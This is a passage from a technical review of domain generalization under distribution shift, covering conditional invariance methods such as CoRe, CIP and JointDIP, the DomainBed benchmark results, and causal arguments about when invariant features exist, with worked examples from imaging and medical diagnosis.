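Invariant features can also prevent some of these failures during training. Wu and colleagues propose joint domain invariant projection (JointDIP), which uses a known conditionally invariant feature, φ_inv(X). It minimizes the source risk while matching the joint distribution of φ(X) and φ_inv(X) between source and target. In the toy glasses example, ordinary marginal matching accepts S, but JointDIP rejects it because S agrees with C much less often at test than in training.

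Wu and colleagues prove that JointDIP finds conditionally invariant features if all classes are equally common in both environments, environments shift only the class means, the features are linear and match exactly, and φ_inv has a different mean in each class. The last condition ensures that classes haven't swapped places. Each class forms a cloud of points with coordinates φ(X) and φ_inv(X), and an exact match means that the clouds occupy the same positions in source and target. Two classes can't have traded positions, because each keeps its own mean of φ_inv in both environments. If their means were equal, a swap could go unnoticed.

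With enough dimensions for the learned features, JointDIP's target risk is then no higher than that of the best classifier built on φ_inv alone. It can be lower because JointDIP can also use features that are invariant between one source and the target but vary in other sources, which CIP would discard. However, the guarantee again assumes that φ_inv is invariant in the target. If the class proportions change, the learner must first estimate w to correct for the change.

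### A few labelled target examples

With labelled examples from the target environment, one can test directly whether a predictor still works. In their 2026 paper on causal invariance, Kostin and colleagues analyse how many such examples are necessary for linear regression with squared error. They study the invariance of Y given selected inputs, so their results do not directly extend the theory of CIP.

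They illustrate the problem with four inputs. X₁ and X₂ cause Y, and X₃ and X₄ are its effects:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + U_Y, X₃ = Y + U₃, X₄ = Y + U₄,

where all noise terms have variance 1. Two sources differ only in the mean of X₁, while the target shifts X₁, X₂ and X₃ directly by t. Every set of inputs that contains X₁ passes a test of invariance across the sources. Invariant causal prediction therefore returns X₁ alone, which is not invariant in the target. Regressions trained on the sources have the following target errors:

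| Inputs used | Mean squared error in the target |
|---|---|
| X₁ | 2 + t² |
| X₁, X₂ | 1 |
| X₁, X₂, X₄ | 1/2 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 |

Using all four inputs is best when the shift t is below about 1.2, and dropping X₃ is best for larger shifts. Source data alone are not enough to determine which case applies.

The procedure of Kostin and colleagues starts from a collection 𝓘 of candidate input sets and trains one regression per set on the source data. It then uses the n_Q labelled target examples in two stages:

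1. On half of the target examples, it fits a new regression that ignores the source data. It discards every candidate whose predictions differ too much from those of this regression. If none remains, it returns the new regression.
2. On the other half, it combines the remaining candidates into a weighted average, discards those that differ too much from the average, and repeats this until nothing changes or no candidate remains. It returns the final average or, if no candidate remains, the closest of the last ones discarded.

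The first stage protects against doing much worse than a learner that uses only target data. The second can reach the error of the best candidate if the target risk of every other candidate is higher by at least order log|𝓘|/n_Q. Kostin and colleagues call these differences margins. The second stage also requires abundant source data, a best candidate whose risk is close to that of the best linear predictor for the target, and a limited change in the input distribution.

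Choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the target examples generally requires margins of order √(log|𝓘|/n_Q). Ignoring constants, with 16 candidates and margins of 0.1, this method requires about 280 target examples, while the two-stage procedure requires about 28.

The guarantee also requires a minimum number of target examples, on the order of d log d for d inputs, regardless of how accurate the best candidate is. Ordinary regression on target data needs on the order of d/ε examples to come within ε of the best linear predictor. For d = 20 and ε = 0.01, again ignoring constants, the guarantee's minimum is about 60 examples, while ordinary regression needs about 2,000.

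With two candidates, no method can do fundamentally better, because any method needs at least about 1/Δ target examples for a margin Δ, even with unlimited source data. It is not known whether the factor log|𝓘| is necessary for larger collections.

In the four-input example, the margins between stable and unstable candidates grow in proportion to t², so a few target examples can rule out the unstable ones when the shift is large. The margin between the two stable sets, {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, X₂, X₄}, is always 1/2. Larger shifts therefore help the learner find an invariant predictor but don't help it choose the better of the two. In simulations with 4 target examples and medium-sized shifts, the procedure could not reliably discard the unstable candidates and did worse than the best invariant regression. With 8 examples, its error was much closer to that of the invariant regression.

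The candidates do not have to come from an invariance test. In one experiment, Kostin and colleagues predicted the activity of one gene from nine others. Invariant causal prediction accepted no set of inputs, so they used all 512 possible sets as candidates. The required margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so it is about nine times as large for 512 candidates as for two.

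## What the experiments show

Real photos and neural networks meet the conditions of these theorems only roughly, so experiments are needed to measure how much CoRe and CIP help in practice and how much they worsen predictions when the data distribution doesn't shift.

### CoRe with and without a shift

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen tested CoRe in 2017 on networks of at most five layers and on small images (the face photos were 64 by 48 pixels), so their results are historical. In each of four experiments, the label was strongly linked to a style feature in the training data. One test set had the same link, and another had a different one, usually the reverse. The table gives error rates in per cent, averaged over five training runs on the same data.

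| Label | Style feature | Training images | Grouped examples | Same link: pooled | Same link: CoRe | Changed link: pooled | Changed link: CoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man or woman | Glasses | 16,982 | 500 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 38.5 | 24.1 |
| Glasses or none | Image quality | 20,000 | 5,000 | 2 | 13 | 65 | 28 |
| Child or adult (stick figures) | Movement | 20,000 | 50 | 3 | 4 | 41 | 9 |
| Elephant or horse | Colour | 1,850 | 250 | 24 | 30 | 52 | 30 |

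In the first task, most men in the training photos wore glasses and most women did not. In the second test set, all of the women and none of the men wore glasses. For the image-quality task, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen compressed the photos so mildly that people can barely see the difference, yet the pooled estimator relied on that difference. The last test set contained grey horses and reddish-brown elephants.

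CoRe did worse than the pooled estimator whenever the link stayed the same and better whenever it changed, so the better method depends on how common the change is. For men and women, CoRe's error was 3.9 percentage points higher when the link stayed the same and 14.5 points lower when it changed. Its average error is therefore lower if more than about 21% of future photos follow the reversed pattern. This threshold is 23% for image quality, 21% for the animals and 3% for the stick figures.

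The pooled estimator fails this badly only if the style feature predicts the label well. When Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen compressed the photos less, the estimator's results changed markedly between two neighbouring compression levels, possibly because the weaker compression no longer predicted glasses well enough.

### Which pairs the penalty uses

CoRe's error depended heavily on which photos were paired. On the glasses photos with reversed image quality, its error was 28% when the pairs were different photos of the same person and 13% when the paired photos differed only in quality. In a similar experiment with brightness, pairing photos of different people from the same class removed most of CoRe's advantage. Similarly, the penalty on variance given Y alone failed in the task of classifying men and women.

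For the stick figures, 50 grouped examples worked about as well as 500 or 2,000, but results with 20 varied widely. Fifty may be enough because these drawings differ in few ways.

CoRe also made better use of artificial copies. With 10,000 handwritten digits and 200 rotated copies, it reduced the error on rotated digits from 22% to 10%. One figure caption gives the 22% as an accuracy, evidently by mistake, since the text gives it as an error rate.

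The grouped photos also need to represent both classes. In the task of classifying men and women, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen kept 500 grouped examples but raised the share showing men from 50% to 100%. CoRe's error rose from 24.1% to 35.7% under the reversed link and from 5.9% to 10.1% without a shift. The pooled estimator's error under the reversed link also rose, from 38.5% to 49.4%. That estimator ignores the grouping, so part of the increase in error must come from the change in the training photos.

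With better features, CoRe raised the error less when there was no shift and still reduced it when there was one. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen repeated the balanced version of this task with logistic regression on features from Inception V3, a larger network pretrained on ImageNet. The penalty raised the error without a shift only from 5.5% to 5.9%, and reduced the error under the reversed link from 30.3% to 21.7%. Pretraining on a broad collection of images had therefore not made the features insensitive to glasses.

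CoRe can help even without a deliberate shift if the training set is small, because accidental patterns then look informative. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen trained glasses detectors on five separate sets, each with about 290 photos of only ten people, and tested them on photos of other people. CoRe reduced the error in all five cases, from 22.0% to 17.9% on average. However, they chose the penalty weights on 2,766 labelled validation photos, so someone with only 290 labelled photos could not have tuned the method this well.

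### How invariant the predictions became

Because the classes were balanced, a classifier that used only conditionally invariant features would have the same error in both test sets. CoRe's error was the same for the animals, at 30% in each set. In the other three experiments, its error was two to four times as high after the change, so its predictions still depended on style.

Some of the gap may have other causes. For example, women who wear glasses may be older on average than women who do not, so their photos would differ in more than the style feature. But the image-quality experiment changed only the compression of the photos, and the gap was still 15 percentage points.

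A small penalty does not guarantee invariant predictions either. When men made up 99% of the grouped examples, the variance of CoRe's logits within groups rounded to 0.00 on the test photos, but its error rose from 10.5% with the original link to 32.9% with the reversed one. The network may have shrunk all its logits, so comparing error rates across changes in style is a better test of invariance.

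### CIP and its extensions

Wu and colleagues tested methods that compare environments. They constructed shifts in two image collections and used existing differences in two others:

- **MNIST.** The task is to tell digits below 5 from the rest. Five sources contain digits rotated by −15° to 45°, and the target contains digits rotated by 60°. A harder version adds a white bar whose correlation with the label is 0.8 in three sources and −0.8 in the other two and the target.
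- **CelebA.** The task is to detect a smile, with 20,000 photos in each of three sources and the target. An open mouth has a correlation of 0.9 with smiling in the source nearest to the target and −0.9 in the target. Colour photos are more common among smiling people in the target. In one version this link has the opposite sign in two of the sources, and in another it has the same sign everywhere.
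- **Camelyon17.** The task is to find tumours in images of lymph-node tissue. Three hospitals serve as sources, one as validation data and one as the target.
- **DomainNet.** The task is to tell furniture from mammals in six styles, such as photos, paintings and sketches. Each style serves once as the target.

The table gives target accuracy in per cent. Marginal matching and JointDIP were trained on the nearest source for MNIST and CelebA, and on all sources for the other datasets. The DomainNet figures are averages over the six targets.

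| Data | Ordinary training, nearest source | Ordinary training, all sources | CIP | Marginal matching | JointDIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation only | 96.9 | 94.6 | 94.9 | 97.5 | 97.3 |
| MNIST, rotation and bar | 87.8 | 88.7 | 89.1 | 91.0 | 93.5 |
| CelebA, colour link changes sign | 77.7 | 77.2 | 76.6 | 82.0 | 87.3 |
| CelebA, colour link keeps its sign | 77.7 | 89.6 | 89.7 | 82.0 | 88.7 |
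| Camelyon17 | – | 70.3 | 71.1 | 81.2 | 82.7 |
| DomainNet | – | 80.5 | 80.3 | 82.6 | 82.6 |

CIP was within one percentage point of ordinary training on all sources in every row. Its small lead on Camelyon17 means little, because its accuracy had a standard deviation of 12.5 points over ten runs.

The results on MNIST are similar partly because pooling the sources already weakens the unstable link between the bar and the label. Their correlation across all five sources is only 0.16, so relying on the bar does little to reduce error in ordinary training. This does not explain the first CelebA version, where the pooled correlations for both colour and open mouths had the wrong sign for the target. CIP had more room to improve on ordinary training there, but it did no better.

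JointDIP was more accurate than CIP in five of the six rows, but it also had unlabelled inputs from the target. Marginal matching had the same inputs, so it is the fairer comparison. JointDIP beat it by 2.5 points on MNIST with the bar, 5.3 and 6.7 points on the two versions of CelebA, and 1.5 points on Camelyon17. It had no lead on MNIST without the bar or, on average, on DomainNet. The invariant features were thus most useful where Wu and colleagues had added label-flipping features.

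Both matching methods did much better than CIP on Camelyon17, but the gap is hard to interpret because Wu and colleagues used random colour changes when training the matching methods and not when training CIP. The results also depended on the choice of unlabelled images. Marginal matching reached 81.2% and JointDIP 82.7% with 600,000 separate patches from the target hospital, compared with 88.7% and 91.9% with the inputs of the 85,000 test patches. The separate patches came from different slides and contained tumours much less often than the test patches, so even two samples from one hospital can differ enough to affect the result.

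In further versions of CelebA, the share of smiling people changed from 50% in the sources to 25% or 75% in the target. Importance weighting raised CIP's accuracy by 0.9 to 2.0 points. But ordinary training with importance weights was about as accurate as IW-CIP in all three cases, which suggests that the gain came from the weighting rather than the invariance penalty.

Wu and colleagues also used a simulation to test how many sources CIP needs. Five of the ten inputs shifted across environments, and the target shift was twice as large as any source shift. With a linear classifier, CIP's target accuracy rose from 50.6% with two sources to 72.2% with six and 78.6% with seven, close to its source accuracy of 80.0%. This is consistent with the theoretical minimum of six sources, one more than the number of shifted inputs. A two-layer network reached only 63.8% with eight sources and needed all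 32 possible combinations of source shifts to reach 78.4%. A neural network can therefore need many more sources than the linear theoretical minimum.

The test for detecting failure without target labels worked well on MNIST with the bar, where CIP was right on more than 99% of source images. The resulting limit on the accuracy of marginal matching was close to its actual accuracy. In a simulation where CIP was right only about 82% of the time, the limit was too loose to be useful, though it became tighter when Wu and colleagues used only the inputs on which CIP was confident.

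### Broad benchmarks

A new method can look better than ordinary training just because its designers tuned it more carefully. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test of nine methods on seven image collections, to remove this advantage. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each environment in turn, tried 20 random settings per method and repeated the study three times, which required training 45,900 networks. One of the methods was the class-by-class adversarial matching of Li, Tian and colleagues. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over the seven collections under three rules for choosing the settings.

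| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | Class-by-class matching |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 67.0 | 66.1 |
| One training environment left out at a time | 63.8 | 61.1 |
| Labelled images from the target | 68.9 | 68.7 |

None of the other methods beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average under any rule.

In 2018, Li, Tian and colleagues reported accuracies on PACS of 65.3% for pooled training and 68.9% for their full method. In DomainBed, with settings chosen on the training environments, ordinary training reached 85.7% and class-by-class matching 82.8%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute the strength of ordinary training to a larger pretrained network (ResNet-50), random changes to the training images and careful tuning. These standard techniques raised accuracy far more than matching had, and matching no longer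 helped once they were used.

*Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports similar results from new runs of both methods with ResNet-50. Class-by-class matching was slightly worse than ordinary training on PACS (83.6% against 84.1%) and better on VLCS (76.2% against 74.5%). But the paper also lists an earlier published result of 77.5% for ordinary training on VLCS, which is 3.0 points above the new run. That difference is larger than the 1.7 points between the two methods.

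Other recent work treats the strength of ordinary training as established. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) says the DomainBed result turned the field's attention to rigorous evaluation. Kostin and colleagues (2026) write that ordinary training frequently outperforms invariance methods on realistic benchmarks. They give two reasons: the available sources usually do not determine which features are invariant, and the invariant features may predict the label only weakly in a particular target.

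All the class-by-class comparisons above use networks of moderate size, so they do not show how well conditional matching would work with much larger pretrained models. Those models may already be unaffected by some style features but, like Inception V3, may still rely on others.

### Why constructed and natural shifts give different results

Constructed shifts usually reverse a strong link between style and label. In most natural collections, according to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, the environment changes how the images look but probably carries no information about their labels. A sketch of a dog looks unlike a photo of one, but sketches are not much more likely than photos to show dogs. A classifier then gains little in training by relying on style, so a penalty against doing so has little to correct. The main difficulty is recognizing dogs in an unfamiliar style, and a larger network and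 more varied training images may help with that more than the penalty does.

Random changes to the training images also produce some of the invariance that a penalty is meant to encourage. DomainBed randomly altered colours and turned 10% of images grey for all methods, except on the two digit datasets. If the useful invariances are already known, such changes can supply them, and the penalty adds less.

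Average accuracy also does not test the robustness guarantees, which concern the worst cases. A method that loses two points of accuracy in most environments to avoid a severe failure in a rare one will have a lower average, even if it achieves its aim. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) notes that the natural datasets in DomainBed contain only four or six environments each, too few to compare worst-case performance meaningfully. The good average accuracy of ordinary training is therefore weak evidence of how it performs under rare and severe shifts.

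DomainBed's results count against class-by-class matching as a general replacement for ordinary training, but they do not test CoRe, because none of the nine methods in DomainBed uses IDs. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen compared CoRe only with the pooled estimator and other variance penalties. They designed their settings to contain a harmful link, so their results do not show how often such links occur.

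### Choosing settings without target labels

Every method with a penalty needs a value for its weight λ, and accuracy on data like the training data is a poor way to choose it. In all four experiments in the first table, CoRe had a higher error than the pooled estimator on such data, so choosing by accuracy there would have favoured the pooled estimator.

The choice is much easier with labelled target images, but the learner is not supposed to have them. On DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST, IRM's accuracy was 51.8% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose its settings on the training environments and 70.2% when they chose them on the target. The figures for ordinary training were 52.0% and 58.5%, so IRM was ahead only when target labels were used. For class-by-class matching, they were 51.9% and 62.0%. On the five natural collections, however, matching averaged 64.3% even with target labels,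 one point below the 65.3% for ordinary training.

Wu and colleagues chose the settings for MNIST and CelebA using 10% of the target labels, which for CelebA is about 2,000 labelled photos. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the premise of domain adaptation. Tuning on target labels also favours methods with more settings to choose from. JointDIP had 25 combinations of penalty weights and CIP had five, while ordinary training had no penalty weight to tune. CIP's failure to outperform ordinary training is more telling because CIP had this advantage.

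Such tuning can also hide the risks of marginal matching. On MNIST with the bar, Wu and colleagues found that large penalty weights could lead marginal matching to learn the label-flipping bar. The 91.0% in the table is for a weight chosen with target labels, and a learner without those labels might have picked a harmful weight. The Camelyon17 comparison is more realistic in this respect, because Wu and colleagues chose the settings on a separate validation hospital.

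Tuning a method separately for each dataset can matter as much as the choice of method. In a simulation with shifted inputs and changed class proportions, Wu and colleagues first chose one setting for all ten generated datasets and then a separate setting for each. Using separate settings raised IRM's accuracy from 71.9% to 86.7% and CIP's from 75.7% to 79.3%, so IRM overtook CIP.

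## When informative invariant features may not exist

Wu and colleagues assume some conditionally invariant features help to predict the label, but some tasks may have no such features. They argue that these features arise naturally when the label causes some of the inputs and that process stays the same in new environments. Whether a real task meets these conditions depends on what its label means and what else influences the inputs.

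### What the label means

In a footnote, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen ask whether an elephant has to be grey to count as an elephant. They treated colour as a style feature in their animal experiment, and CoRe did worse than the pooled estimator on photos with the usual colours. If all future elephants are grey, robustness to colour changes brings no benefit to offset this loss. Labelled sources show how much elephants' colour has varied so far, but not how much it will vary later. It is up to the users of the classifier to decide whether a pink toy should count as an elephant.

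When people label existing photos, the label is an effect of the photo, so the usual anticausal argument does not apply directly. Mahajan and colleagues cover this case with a model that has both a true class, which determines the object in the photo, and a recorded label, which people assign from the object's core features. If a new camera changes only style and the mix of objects stays the same, the distribution of core features given the recorded label does not change.

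Labelling errors become a problem when class proportions change. Suppose a frame is visible exactly when a person wears glasses, and annotators mislabel 10% of photos at random. If half of the people wear glasses, a frame is visible in 90% of the photos labelled "glasses". If only 10% wear glasses, 9% of all photos correctly receive that label and another 9% receive it by mistake, so only 50% of the photos with that label show a frame. The frame's visibility is conditionally invariant given the true class but not given the recorded label. Comparing sources would reveal this only if their class proportions differed, but carefully relabelling a sample would reveal it even if they were equal.

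### Causes and effects of the label

In the simplest anticausal graph, the environment can affect the label Y and the style S, but it has no arrow into the core feature C:

environment → Y → C
environment → S ← Y

The mechanism that produces C from Y then fixes P(C|Y), whatever happens to P(Y). If C is instead a cause of Y, the graph is

environment → C → Y.

Now P(Y|C) is fixed, and P(C|Y) generally changes with P(C), as in the earlier example of a feature that causes the label. If smoking is less common in one region than in another, a smaller share of its lung-disease patients are smokers, even if smoking is equally harmful in both.

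A cause C of Y can still be conditionally invariant if new environments change only other inputs and leave P(C) alone. If C is smoking, this requires the same share of smokers everywhere, whereas the anticausal graph requires only that the disease have the same effects everywhere. Methods that look for causes of the label have the opposite restriction, because their predictor is vacuous in anticausal problems, as *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022) points out.

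Knowledge of the subject often establishes the causal direction, as when a disease precedes its symptoms. Labelled sources with different class proportions also help, because with two classes and an imperfect predictor C, at most one of P(C|Y) and P(Y|C) can stay the same across them. These sources cannot rule out that a new environment will alter the mechanism, for example through a drug that suppresses the symptom.

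### A shared cause of the label and the core feature

Conditional invariance can fail in an anticausal problem even if every mechanism stays the same. Suppose age affects both a disease Y and a marker C on a scan:

environment → age → Y → C
age → C

The marker is positive in 90% of ill patients of any age, in 10% of healthy younger patients and in 50% of healthy older ones. The disease affects 10% of younger and 20% of older patients. If older patients make up 20% of one hospital's patients and 80% of another's, the marker is positive in 17% of healthy patients at the first hospital and 41% at the second. Since the marker has only two values, any function of it is either constant or equivalent to the marker, so no informative conditionally invariant feature exists.

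Including age as a feature can solve the problem if the hospitals record it. Within each age group, the disease is equally common at both hospitals, and the marker has the same distribution given Y. By Bayes' rule, a patient with a positive marker therefore has a 50% probability of being ill if younger and 31% if older, at either hospital. Without age, the probability is 42% at the first hospital and 32% at the second.

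Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, including Heinze-Deml, prove this in general in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024). They consider a covariate V, such as age or body mass index, that affects both the disease Y and the biomarker X. If only P(V) changes between environments, P(Y|X,V) stays the same because it depends only on P(X|Y,V) and P(Y|V), but P(Y|X) generally changes. They conclude that a model is generally not robust if it ignores V or learns features independent of V, as some common invariance methods do. Many diagnostic models leave out such covariates even when they are available.

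In one simulation by Blaas and colleagues, the effect is extreme. Within each group of patients, the biomarker follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. When V = 0, it averages −1 in healthy patients and 1 in ill ones, and when V = 1, it averages 3 and −3. The disease affects 80% of patients with V = 0 and 90% of those with V = 1. A reading of 3 therefore almost certainly means illness if V = 0 and health if V = 1. Without V, the probability of illness at that reading is 62% when 40% of patients have V = 1, but 11% when 90% do. The predictor that used V stayed optimal as P(V) changed. The predictor without V did worse than the best possible predictor without V, and so did an invariance method, even though they had tuned its settings on the shifted distributions. In another simulation, where V added little information, all the predictors did about equally well.

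The advice reverses if V is not a cause of Y but shares a hidden cause with it, and environments change P(V|Y) while P(Y) stays the same. P(Y|V) then changes, so P(Y|X,V) does too. Image quality in the glasses experiment is a variable of this kind, and giving the classifier a direct measurement of it would not have helped. In a simulation of this case, neither P(Y|X) nor P(Y|X,V) was robust, and the invariance method did slightly better than P(Y|X).

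Blaas and colleagues also predicted four groups of heart conditions from about 21,800 electrocardiograms. When they raised the share of test patients over 74 from 25% to 90%, including age brought small gains for some conditions but no consistent improvement. They checked that the rate of each condition at a given age stayed about the same, but this had to be roughly true because they created the shift by selecting test patients by age. Including age therefore did little harm under this shift, but the experiment is weak evidence that real hospitals differ in this way.

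With several labelled sources that record V, one can check whether P(Y|V) and P(X|Y,V) are stable across them. One cannot distinguish the two cases with a single source. Checking stability in the target requires labels or medical knowledge, such as good reason to believe that the risk of a heart condition at a given age is the same in two countries. Even then, a new recording device could change P(X|Y,V), and comparing disease rates by age would not detect that change.

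### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues start from a requirement on individual predictions instead of distributions. Let Z be an attribute that should not affect the prediction, and let X(z) be the input that would have occurred if Z had been z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

with probability 1 for all z and z′. For example, a model that predicts a film's star rating from a review should give the same answer if someone replaces the name of a comedy actor with that of a romance actor.

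Nobody observes both versions of a naturally written review, so ordinary data cannot confirm the property. They do allow a test of an independence condition that it implies. This condition depends on the causal structure, as do the further assumptions behind the robustness guarantee:

| Structure | Implied condition | Further assumptions for the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Y causes X | f(X) independent of Z given Y | None |
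| X causes Y, and a hidden cause links Y and Z | f(X) independent of Z | Purely spurious association, additive effects |
| X causes Y, and selection of the data links Y and Z | f(X) independent of Z given Y | Purely spurious association |

An association is purely spurious if, once Z is known, the part of X that Z does not affect contains all the information X has about Y. The implied condition in the last row also depends on this assumption.

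Enforcing the wrong independence condition can discourage a model from using a useful feature. Suppose readers vote on whether product reviews are helpful, so the text causes the label. Half the reviews are detailed and half are about books, and these two properties are independent. All book reviews are positive and all others are negative, and readers find a review helpful if it is detailed or about a book. Detail is then independent of sentiment, and a good predictor should use it. But among helpful reviews, all the negative ones are detailed and only half of the positive ones are. Penalizing dependence on sentiment given the label would therefore discourage the use of detail.

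The guarantee covers environments that have the same causal graph and the same P(Y) but differ in the hidden cause or in how people selected the data. Under the assumptions in the table, the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest training risk also has the lowest risk of all such predictors in the new environment. Without additivity, a hidden cause can change how the text affects the label. For example, if book buyers prefer long reviews and other customers prefer short ones, the relation between length and votes depends on the share of reviews that are about books.

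This property differs from conditional invariance across environments because Z is an attribute of each example, not an environment label. But in the anticausal graph, if environments differ only in a hidden common cause of Y and Z, the part of X that Z does not affect is also conditionally invariant.

Experiments by Veitch and colleagues support matching the penalty to the causal structure. In one, they altered the words "the" and "a" in Amazon reviews so that their form carried information about the label. Reversing the alteration changed 1.4% of predicted labels with a penalty on dependence given the label, which suits this anticausal task, and 2.8% at best with a penalty on overall dependence. In an anticausal task with natural product reviews, the overall penalty made predictions more sensitive to changes in sentiment words.

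Passing an independence test does little to show that individual predictions are invariant. Suppose Z and a hidden variable are independent fair coin flips, and X is 1 exactly when they differ. X is independent of Z, yet changing Z with the hidden variable fixed always changes X. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that no set of independence conditions guarantees even a minimum probability that a two-valued prediction stays the same when Z changes. Altering the inputs directly, as Veitch and colleagues did, therefore tests invariance more informatively.

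Fawkes and Evans also prove that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a predictor is counterfactually invariant only if it ignores every input that Z affects. If Z affects all of them, only constant predictors qualify. A similar argument applies to conditional invariance. When the inputs take finitely many values and their class distributions can change freely, an informative feature is invariant only if sums of unrelated probabilities are exactly equal.

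"Almost all" here refers to models without special structure. Real systems can have such structure, like the camera that brightens two pixels equally, so the result does not prove that useful invariant features are rare in practice. It does mean that we need a specific reason to expect them, such as knowledge of how a camera works or which inputs it cannot affect.

### Several shifts at once

A dataset can contain several attributes that relate to the label in different ways. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that no single independence condition is right for all of them. In their graph, core features cause the label. If the environment also correlates with the core features, as when one hospital treats more women than another, only conditions applied within each environment remain valid. A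 learner can then compare the features of images from the same hospital that have different attributes, but should not force the two hospitals' features to match.

Kaur and colleagues tested their method on digits whose colour and rotation both changed. The method, which selects a separate condition for each attribute, was 54.1% accurate, compared with 39.6% for IRM, 32.2% for class-by-class matching and 25.2% for ordinary training. It had the advantage of being given the relation between each attribute and the label. Someone has to supply this relation except in special cases where, as they show, it can be inferred from the data. One such case is when all attributes are recorded, those correlated with the label are all linked to it in the same way, and the environment is unrelated to the core features.

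Even when the core feature is conditionally invariant, a network trained to satisfy the condition on the sources may not learn that feature. Mahajan and colleagues constructed data with a stable feature whose relation to the label was complicated and an unstable feature whose relation was simple. The stable feature had similar class distributions in both sources. Ordinary training reached 57.6% accuracy in the target, and three versions of class-by-class matching reached between 55.9% and 64.7%. Pairing examples with the same value of the stable feature reached 77.8%. Mahajan and colleagues suspect that networks learn the simple feature first and then transform it until its class distributions match. A small matching penalty on labelled sources therefore does not prove that the network has learned a core feature.

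### Using partial invariance

Some methods can use weaker forms of invariance. JointDIP, for example, can add features that are invariant between only one source and the target. Another approach allows even the mechanism that produces the label to change, as long as the mechanisms that produce some of the label's effects stay the same.

Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, develop this approach for a learner with labelled sources and unlabelled target inputs. They look for a set S of inputs such that

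Pₑ(Y=y | X_S=x) = ρ_y(x, ψₑ(x)).

The function ρ_y is the same in every environment e, so the learner can estimate it from the sources. The function ψₑ can change, but it does not involve the label, so unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate it.

For two classes, the calculation is like the earlier estimate of the pneumonia rate from the share of patients who cough, but done separately for each value of x. Suppose a blood marker averages 5 in ill older patients and 2 in healthy older patients at every hospital. If older patients at a new hospital average 2.6, their disease rate q satisfies 5q + 2(1 − q) = 2.6, so q is 20%. If younger patients average 4 when ill and 1 when healthy, an overall average of 1.15 implies a rate of 5%. These estimates are correct even if the relation between age and disease was completely different at the source hospitals. Here ψₑ(x) is the marker's average at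 age x, and ρ_y solves the equation.

Goddard and Xiang prove that this works for L classes under three conditions:

- The learner uses L − 1 effects of Y whose mechanisms and noise are the same in every environment.
- S includes all other causes of these effects and no effects of Y.
- At every x, the L × L matrix with the effects' class averages and a final row of ones is invertible.

Y may have a hidden cause if that cause does not also influence the chosen effects. In the example, age would therefore have to be recorded. Invariant causal prediction, by contrast, requires the mechanism of Y itself to stay the same.

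The method predicts the most probable class given x, so it would classify every older patient in the example as healthy. The same assumptions allow better predictions, because the marker's whole distribution given disease and age is invariant. Bayes' rule could therefore combine the 20% rate with each patient's marker reading.

When S and the effects are unknown, the algorithm searches for a combination with a low estimated target risk and similar average prediction errors for the effects across sources. A theorem bounds how much the chosen classifier's risk can exceed that of the best valid combination. The bound grows with the estimation errors and with any change in the effects' class averages between source and target. It also includes a sampling term that shrinks as the number of target inputs grows. Small differences between classes magnify these errors, as with the earlier estimates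 of class proportions.

In two-class simulations where the label's mechanism changed, the method was about 95% accurate, compared with about 45% for an ordinary neural network. It also did best at inferring the brightness of a lamp in a physical experiment with a small optical tunnel. However, none of the competing methods used the unlabelled target inputs. The tunnel environments differed in how often each brightness occurred, so a label-shift correction would have been a more demanding comparison.

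Labelled source data can show whether the marker's averages given disease and age have been stable so far, but neither those data nor the unlabelled target inputs can show that the averages are the same at the new hospital. If the new hospital's laboratory equipment adds 0.6 to every reading, older patients average 3.2 instead of 2.6, and the estimated disease rate doubles to 40%. Detecting the mistake would require some diagnoses from the new hospital or a calibration of its equipment.
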